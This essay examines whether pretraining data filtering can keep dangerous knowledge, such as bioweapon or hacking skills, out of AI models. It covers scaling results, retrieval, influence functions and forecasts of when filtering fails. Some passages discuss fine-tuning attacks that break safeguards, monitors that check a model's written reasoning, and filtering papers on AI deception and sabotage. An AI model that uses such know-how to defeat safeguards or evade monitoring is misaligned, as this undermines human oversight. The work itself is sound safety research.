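A classifier that does well in tests can still make a poor filter, so the only reliable way to test a filter is to train a model on the filtered data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) compared six ways of finding text about weapons of mass destruction. The most accurate classifier needed too much compute to run on everything, so the researchers used it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less compute. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data, although filtering was meant to lower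 that score. The researchers suspect this happened because they had tested the classifiers on artificial documents, which differ from real web pages.

### What filtering did to a 7-billion-parameter model

*Deep Ignorance* trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, identical except for their data. It tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the paper dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version, where the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The best filter removed more than 8% of the pretraining documents, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

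The researchers then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of papers about the subject. Scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after training broke down more than ten times sooner, and some failed even when the fine-tuning text was ordinary Wikipedia articles.

The filtered models' slow recovery is also indirect evidence about implicit inference. If they had inferred most of the missing biology from the rest of their training data, a little fine-tuning should have brought it out, as it did in the models whose knowledge was only suppressed. It didn't, which suggests that the knowledge was mostly absent.

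The experiment leaves much doubt about whether filtering would work on stronger models. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard test, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove. The fine-tuning attack also took only 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker could easily run it for longer. Good data may be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to create.

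### Larger models fell further behind

If larger models are better at inferring what a filter removed, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models should shrink with size. Rathi and Radford found the opposite in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the gap as a compute slowdown. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute C reaches a certain loss on medical text, and an unfiltered model reaches the same loss with only C₀. Then

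slowdown = C / C₀

The slowdown grew with model size under both methods. For the largest models tested, it was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal.

These slowdowns correspond roughly to differences in model size. If developers train on 20 tokens per parameter, compute is about 120N², where N is the number of parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 then means that the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 22 million. With document filtering, the equivalent ordinary model has about 330 million. The 22-million estimate is below the smallest model that Rathi and Radford trained, so the exact factor of 7,000 depends on extending their curve downwards, although the trend does not.

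Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports similar results from a different method, GRAM. A GRAM model has a separate module for each sensitive subject, and only that module learns from text on the subject. Deleting the module worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between models with and without the module again widened with size.

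However, a growing slowdown does not mean that the filtered model is getting more ignorant. Suppose that the loss on the removed subject falls as C^(−α) without filtering and as C^(−β) with it, where β is smaller than α. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − β/α)  and  C₀ ∝ C^(β/α)

Both quantities grow with C, so the filtered model falls further behind the unfiltered one while still learning more about the removed subject. The next table starts from the measured slowdown for token removal, with β set to half of α purely for illustration.

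| Compute used on filtered data | Slowdown | Unfiltered model with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 7,000 | 22 million parameters |
| 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 220,000 | 120 million parameters |
| 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 million | 690 million parameters |

Under the same assumption, the last row for document filtering would correspond to an ordinary model with about 10 billion parameters, which could have quite a lot of medical knowledge. When filtering stops working depends on what the filtered model can do, so a developer should track the model's absolute score and treat the slowdown as secondary.

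### Why the trend may not continue to frontier scale

The largest training runs use more than 250,000 times as much compute as Rathi and Radford's largest model. Small models are weak at the abilities that would defeat a filter, so an experiment on them would show the gap widening even if it closed in larger models. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility, which they call U-shaped scaling, and suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter.

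More unwanted text will also slip through as datasets grow. If a filter misses a fixed share of it, a dataset 400 times larger will contain about 400 times as much missed text. Larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn something. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter filter compensated for a poor classifier but made the models worse at everything else.

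Both studies also measured the gap by average loss. A filtered model might predict medical text poorly overall and still have inferred the one fact a developer most wanted to remove.

### Four ways for filtering to fail

A filtered model can get hold of the missing information in four ways, and only one depends mainly on implicit inference.

| How the model gets the information | Does it need implicit inference? | Evidence so far |
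|---|---|---|
| It finds a document by searching | No | Models with 6.9 billion parameters can already use such documents |
| It learned from documents that the filter missed | Very little | Likely with any imperfect filter |
| It derives the information in writing from general science | Partly | Likely to improve quickly, but no clean test |
| It inferred the information in training from leftover evidence | Yes | Shown in fine-tuning, but not for dangerous facts in pretraining |

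Missed documents and leftover evidence are hard to tell apart in practice. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of passages that models completed word for word even though a filter had removed matching text. One was a numbered table of contents, which a model can continue by following the pattern. Another was a classroom slide about which atoms gain or lose electrons, and the filter left in many other documents that explain the same chemistry in different words.

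The closest thing to a test of leftover evidence in pretraining comes from grammar experiments. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and the models still learned the construction from related ones. Oba and colleagues gave models only indirect evidence about how to use invented words, and the models failed to generalise. Christoph and colleagues tested facts instead of grammar, and found that models recalled some facts even when the two names involved never appeared together in the matched training text. They attribute this to lucky default answers and to transfer from related facts. These results show that leftover evidence can sometimes be enough, but they come from small models and fairly easy inferences, so they are weak evidence about whether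 a model could infer an obscure technical detail. Obscure details were already the weak point of the city experiment in *Connecting the Dots*.

The two failures can also combine. Huang and colleagues' models needed only a few examples of a connection to generalise it, so a filter that catches 99% of the documents about a dangerous connection could be almost as ineffective as no filter.

Search was the first way around filtering, and documents that the filter misses are a problem at every scale. Next, models will probably derive the filtered facts in writing, because they reason much better in writing than without it. For most facts, the ability to infer them during training from the evidence left in the data should come last. The main exceptions are facts that nobody can derive from theory, such as the result of a particular experiment. If traces of that result are scattered through other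 papers, a model might absorb it in training long before it could work it out in writing.

### Isolated facts and long procedures

The biology tests in *Deep Ignorance* mostly ask for isolated facts. A filter can work well on such a fact when only a few documents contain it and little other text points to it. It works badly when the fact follows from ordinary textbooks, no matter how carefully developers delete documents.

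One missing step can make the rest of a long procedure useless, so the developer can concentrate on the step for which the filtered data contains the least evidence. For example, suppose a model can supply each of four steps with 95% probability, because they are in textbooks, and the fifth with only 10%. It then gets the whole procedure right about 8% of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.1). But if the user learns the fifth step elsewhere, the chance rises to 81%. Failing to filter out a document is also worse for a procedure than for a fact, because one manual left in the data can supply all the steps.

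Some procedures consist almost entirely of general skills, and hacking seems to be one of them. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, while trying to keep its general coding skills. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the filtered model scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar model without these measures. The failure rate doubled, but the filtered model still beat its predecessor.

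This is a far weaker effect than *Deep Ignorance* found for biology. Scale may be part of the reason, but the tests differ too much to conclude that filtering fails in large models. Finding a software flaw relies heavily on ordinary programming, and the model may be able to try things and learn from the results. We can't tell from Moonshot's comparison how much its filter missed, or how much the model worked out from its knowledge of code. Whatever the explanation, the result is bad for a developer, because general progress added more ability than the filter removed.

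### Does search make filtering pointless?

*Deep Ignorance* tested this objection with 1,000 questions written from the summaries of biology papers, asked with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but came close to the unfiltered model with it. So filtering removes knowledge from a model's parameters but doesn't stop the model from using that knowledge when it is in the prompt.

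The researchers first replied, in a footnote, that a person with a search tool could use it directly, so the model would add little. O'Brien (2026), one of the two lead researchers, has since withdrawn that argument. O'Brien can code but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock, so a model can help even with work a person could do alone. O'Brien now expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve, and thinks it isn't enough on its own for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

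The objection is weaker for models that a company runs on its own servers. The company can see what the model searches for and reads. It can also keep sensitive documents in a separate database for approved users, so the filtered model's ability to use them becomes an advantage. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the filtered knowledge has to do more of its reasoning in writing, which gives a monitor more to check. This argument is good for now, but it weakens as models get better at reasoning without written steps, which GPT-6 Astra's results suggest could happen quickly.

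A company with a perfect monitor wouldn't need the filter, but an attacker who gets past an imperfect one still has to supply the missing information, so the filter helps unless that information is easy to find. The open-book test probably makes finding it look too easy, because the researchers put the right summary in the prompt. A real search also returns irrelevant and contradictory pages, and a model that knows nothing about a subject may be worse at choosing between them.

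Open-weight models have no such second line of defence. The researchers found that circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of an unwanted subject, made filtered models much worse at using the summaries. But no combination of defences they tried worked when they both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt. For these models, the retrieval objection is largely right that filtering isn't enough on its own. Filtering is still useful because it makes attacks harder for people who lack good data.

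Web search also matters less when the danger comes from the model itself. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how an AI system could deceive people or sabotage their work. A model might otherwise learn from these papers through out-of-context reasoning. A company can block such a model's web access during a safety test, but the model would still have whatever it inferred in training. Implicit inference may therefore matter more for this use of filtering than for keeping weapons knowledge from users.

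### Tracing an inference back to its documents

If a model does infer something dangerous, its developer could try to find the documents responsible, remove them and train again. Both Chen and colleagues and Rathi and Radford propose choosing what to filter by its effect on the model instead of its subject. The usual tool is an influence function, which estimates how a model's answer would change if one document had been missing from its training. For a training document z and an answer q, the score is

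influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the direction the parameters would have to move to change the loss on the document, and ∇L(q) is the same for the answer. H describes how the loss curves around the trained model. Roughly, a document scores highly if learning it also makes the answer more likely. Nobody can calculate H⁻¹ exactly for a large model, so researchers approximate it.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three of these on small models. They trained one model on the full training data and another on the same data without any text that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. By comparing the two models, they could identify which text the first had learned from and check whether the influence scores picked it out. On average, the highest-scoring text was relevant, but it often did not contain the property. They also cite earlier work on models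 with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30–55% of the time.

The method flags documents that never state the fact, which might be useful for finding leftover evidence. But the test can't show whether it flags the right ones, because the researchers chose properties that specific examples carry and deliberately avoided any that emerge only from many examples together, as a latent fact does.

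The coin task shows why this is a problem. Deleting any one of the 122 flips would hardly change a perfect learner's 96% confidence, so every document would get a tiny score. A developer would have to delete about 106 of the flips to bring the confidence down to 60%. Deleting ordinary laboratory protocols on that scale would remove a lot of useful training data.

Tracing also requires a model that already makes the inference, and the developer then has to do another training run to find out whether the deletions worked. Tracing might help repair a filter when a few unusual documents contain most of the evidence, but it is much less promising when the evidence is spread thinly across a whole field.

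### What developers report doing

Developers say that they filter their training data, but they usually don't say how much they filter or how well it works. In 2025 OpenAI reported that it had removed harmful content from its open-weight model's pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies have the resources for this kind of research but are extremely secretive about their training.

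Anthropic has published more, though mostly about experiments. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, filtering lowered a model's score on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing would score 25%. The company describes this as a 33% reduction because filtering removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. Tests of general knowledge, coding and prose showed no significant loss. But the unfiltered model scored only slightly better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence about models that know the subject well. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will. It also acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

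Other developers use "safety filtering" to mean something much narrower. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit material from Beam's training text, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Removing this material does not affect whether a model could infer a dangerous fact.

Moonshot's comparison is the most useful of these disclosures because it gives scores with and without filtering for a very large model. It would be more useful if Moonshot had also reported how much text it removed and repeated the comparison at several smaller sizes. Developers already train smaller models to plan their large ones. They could train two versions of each, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and test both without search or written reasoning. This would show whether the gap in scores is still widening as models grow.

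## How much warning could a developer get?

A developer who had a good estimate of the point at which filtering fails could probably get between a few months and two years of warning. Nobody has such an estimate yet, and a fairly ordinary error in it would eliminate most of the warning. The developer would also have to guess how fast models will improve, and in 2026 the pace seems to have changed sharply at some companies.

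### From a predicted scale to a date

Lead time is the time between a credible warning that an ability is coming and its arrival. Suppose a forecast from small models puts the failure point at an effective compute of C*, and the developer's best model is now at C₀. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, then

lead time in years = log₁₀(C* / C₀) / log₁₀ G

G is the yearly growth in physical compute multiplied by the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same ability a year later with about a sixth of the compute. Growth in physical compute is less certain. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, but some companies may not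 have kept up that pace.

The table shows three growth rates. In this invented example, the developer's best model is at 10²⁶ FLOP and the predicted failure point is 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead time if the forecast is right | Lead time if the true failure point is ten times lower | Warning lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold (algorithms only) | 22.8 months | 7.4 months | 15.4 months |
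| 12-fold (physical compute also doubles) | 16.4 months | 5.3 months | 11.1 months |
| 24-fold (physical compute also quadruples) | 12.8 months | 4.1 months | 8.7 months |

The tenfold error removes 68% of the developer's expected lead time at all three growth rates. Faster growth makes the error smaller in months, but it shortens the whole warning in the same proportion, so the fraction lost depends only on the size of the error and the distance to the failure point. If the failure point were a thousandfold away, a tenfold error would remove only a third of the warning. The developer therefore has a reason to start forecasting early, though a forecast over a longer distance will usually have a larger error too.

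A warning is useful only if the developer can still improve the filter before pretraining starts. If preparing the data and training the model take six months, a warning of 5.3 months comes too late for that model.

New abilities also arrive in steps, with each new model. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year and a new flagship comes out every six months, each model has about 3.5 times the effective compute of the one before. In the example, the forecast would then be that filtering fails with the third model from now, when it would actually fail with the next one.

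### Which growth rate?

The sixfold figure is an average over general benchmarks, and other ways of measuring progress give very different results. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the failure point would shift the date by 3.6 years.

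Part of the difference probably comes from scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. In Davidson's made-up example, a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by only about 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who measured efficiency on the small models in a ladder could therefore underestimate how fast it grows and expect the ability later than it appears. Patel and Han also covered only public pretraining recipes, which would lower their figure further.

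If most of the efficiency gain comes from better text, then "effective compute" partly measures changes in the same text that developers filter. A new collection with more scientific papers might raise benchmark scores a little but add many clues to a deleted fact, while a more strictly filtered collection might do the reverse. A growth rate from general benchmarks may therefore be badly wrong for latent facts, and the developer would do better to measure how quickly models get better at inferring those facts from one training recipe to the next.

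The formula also assumes steady growth. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If growth in effective compute sped up by the same factor, the 22.8 months in the table would shrink to 11.4, with a range of 7.6 to 17.5.

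Outsiders can't check this figure well. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In the same month, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole and a steady rise in the company's internal capability index. Gemini 4 Argon itself scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview the following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits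 AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two accounts may be compatible, since AI can contribute to a model without speeding up the whole process. Either way, a steady index is only mild reassurance, because it describes the average of several past models and the developer needs to know about the next one. When the failure point is only two or three models away, a single model above the trend can eliminate the warning. The cause makes little difference, because extra investment shortens the lead time as much as better algorithms do.

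### Compute, loss and capability scores as clocks

Training compute alone is a poor guide to when an ability will appear. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* points out that the strongest models may still have used more.

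This makes even C₀ uncertain for a forecaster outside the company, and it means a warning stated in raw FLOP can become outdated. Suppose a ladder puts the failure point at 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same ability will need only about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. A developer waiting for the first run above 10²⁶ FLOP would pass the failure point without noticing.

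Pretraining loss avoids this problem because it reflects both compute and better methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a shared measure of progress and published the company's own figures. Suppose an ability appears at loss L*, the current loss is L₀, and the loss falls by r each year. The lead time is then

lead time in years = (L₀ − L*) / r

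However, r has not been steady. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used published figures for 13 OpenAI models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. If an ability appears at a loss 0.05 below the current one, the old rate gives a lead time of 27 months and the new rate gives less than four. A forecaster in January 2026 would have had more than three years of data supporting the slower rate.

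Some of this acceleration could come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of held-out text from its own code, and that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. The post also notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens, although that change came with GPT-4o, long before the bend in the curve. A sevenfold change is probably too large to be entirely an artefact, but the new rate is based on less than a year of models.

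Loss also leaves out what models gain in post-training, the stage after pretraining, which now includes a lot of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Kaplan compares loss with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Faisal (2026) gives the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
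|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3. A forecast based on loss would have missed most of the improvement in o1 and o3.

For filtering, I think the best clock depends on how the model gets the missing information.

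If a model infers a latent fact during pretraining, loss is a sensible measure, because the inference happens while the loss is falling. If the model derives the fact in writing, the capability score is more relevant. A developer should track both, but should not expect either to transfer to another company's models. For example, Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token, as Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

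Developers also can't use a loss figure to anticipate a particular ability until someone has measured how the two are related. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know which ones. Capability scores have a different problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

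### The record of AI forecasts

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own, and found that most predicted slower progress than occurred (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath (hard maths problems) by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
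| 80% success on three-hour tasks by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| An unsolved maths problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, but formal validation could take several years |

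Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a rate between the fast trend and the older, slower one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, though on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. A developer tracking accuracy on latent facts could easily make the same mistake.

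One general acceleration lies behind most of these misses, so they are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of independent misses would be. Some forecasts also held up. Todd's prediction of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 seems on track, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. Still, nearly all the errors on technical abilities went in the same direction as the GPT-6 Astra miss, so a developer should allow more room for an early arrival than for a late one.

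### A test that could give a warning

A developer could test its forecasts by planting fictional latent facts in pretraining data and predicting when larger models will infer them. This extends the clue-level design for small models, which varies the number of clues for each fact. The developer would instead keep the amount of evidence fixed and vary how many documents it is spread across, since clues in the same document are much easier to combine. Nobody seems to have run such a test.

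1. The developer invents several hundred facts of different kinds, such as the location of a fictional city, the constant in a formula or a missing step in a harmless procedure. It keeps them secret so that they don't end up in other training data.
2. It writes 200 clues to each fact. For some facts it puts 20 clues in each of 10 documents, for others four clues in each of 50, and for the rest one clue in each of 200. It also includes some names with no clues at all, to measure guessing.
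3. It trains a model ladder on text that contains these documents, with several runs at each size. It tests every model without search or written reasoning, both before and after post-training.
4. It fits accuracy to compute, loss and dispersion, and publishes a prediction for a model ten times larger than any in the ladder, with an 80% range.
5. It trains that model and publishes the error, first as a factor of compute and then in months.

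The developer can convert the forecast's error to months with the same formula used for lead time. If the large model does as well as the fit predicted for a model with three times its compute, the forecast was late by a factor of three in compute, or four to seven months at the growth rates in the first table.

Publishing the prediction in advance matters because a forecaster who already knows the answers can choose whatever happens to fit them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six forecasting methods by backtesting, fitting each to older models and checking it on newer ones. Backtesting takes few resources and is useful for choosing a method, but it can't rule out this kind of selection.

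The test would be cheap compared with frontier training. At the price per FLOP in *Alignment Pretraining*, a ladder of five sizes from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, with three runs at each, would cost about $66,000, and the larger model, at 10²³ FLOP, about $150,000. Together, these runs would use about 0.14% of the compute in a 10²⁶-FLOP run. Tuning and staff time would increase the cost, perhaps by several times.

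The harder problem is that the test checks only one tenfold step in compute, while the forecast has to cover three more, from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If the forecast were late by a factor of three at each of those steps, the total error would be 27-fold, nearly as large as the 30-fold distance in the first example.

The developer can reduce this risk by planting the same kinds of facts in its production models. Several hundred facts with 200 short clues each would take a few million tokens, a negligible share of modern pretraining data. Each new flagship model would then add a measurement at full scale, so the developer would be predicting one model ahead instead of extrapolating across three orders of magnitude of scale.

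### What the test would miss

A new architecture could make the forecast unreliable, as looping may have done with GPT-6 Astra. The developer would have to train a new series of models of increasing size whenever the design changes, and errors in past forecasts would be little help in judging how accurate forecasts for the new design are.

Post-training could also change the result between the forecast and the release. A model may have inferred a fact during pretraining but answer questions about it badly until reinforcement learning teaches it to use what it knows. Testing the small models after post-training helps, but they may gain less from that training than large models do.

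The most serious gap is evidence that nobody recognised as relevant, because the developer can't count those clues the way it can count the ones it planted. For example, a paper about an unrelated industrial process might contain the one constant missing from a dangerous procedure. A developer could therefore predict exactly when a model will infer the planted facts and still be wrong about when it will infer the deleted ones.

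### False alarms and late alarms

A false alarm leads the developer to filter more strictly than necessary or to delay a model unnecessarily. Rathi and Radford found that stricter filtering made models worse at everything else. A late alarm can do far more damage. Repeating a 10²⁶-FLOP training run would cost about $150 million at the price per FLOP used above, and that excludes any harm caused if someone uses the model before the developer notices.

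If F is the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a late one and p the probability that the next model will have the ability, raising the alarm is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm cost $20 million and a late one cost $1 billion (both figures are invented), the developer should act at a probability of about 2%. But at that probability, 49 out of 50 alarms would be false, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously.

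A graded response avoids some of this. At a 2% probability, the developer could train more small models or run the warning test again, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars. It could save more expensive steps, such as delaying a release, for higher probabilities. The right threshold for acting also depends on the kind of release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards later. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so its developer should act on weaker evidence.

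Short delays do not make up for poor forecasts. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November 2026 because of concerns about self-improvement. At the growth rates in the first table, effective compute grows by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4 in six weeks. A developer whose estimate of the failure point is wrong by a factor of ten would need to delay for 9 to 15 months to recover the lost time.

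### What companies and laws require

Developers' safety frameworks rely mostly on testing models and less on predicting what the next one will do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers use these frameworks to name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, and to explain when they will test for them and how the results will affect their decisions. The usual example is the ability to help people with basic technical knowledge make a biological or chemical weapon.

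Early versions contained explicit rules for testing again between models. OpenAI's first draft, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for a sixfold interval, or every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold interval, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. The companies have since rewritten all three documents, but the numbers show what such a rule can do:

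| Increase in effective compute before a new test | Time at 6-fold yearly growth | Time at 24-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 4-fold | 9.3 months | 5.2 months |
| 6-fold | 12 months | 6.8 months |

A re-test only detects an ability the model already has. For the test to give a warning, the developer has to set an alarm level below the dangerous one by at least as much as a model can improve between tests. Otherwise, if the developer re-tests after each fourfold increase in scale, a model could pass one test just below the scale at which it would fail and be at almost four times that scale by the next test.

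More recent documents do track trends. Anthropic has used its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index in the evaluations under its scaling policy, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. That access would help them estimate the growth rate in the lead-time formula, but none of this measures whether a model can infer what a filter removed.

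Google's Argon report likewise assesses weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, with no separate category for implicit inference. If a filter failed, the company might see a higher score on its weapons tests, but that would come after training, when it could no longer change the data without starting again.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but not to predict when a model will reach them. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below that amount, although the law can still apply to a company because of its larger models.

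The closest thing to a forecasting duty is in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution. The code does not single out implicit inference, so a company could give a date for dangerous biological abilities in general without estimating when its filter will stop working.
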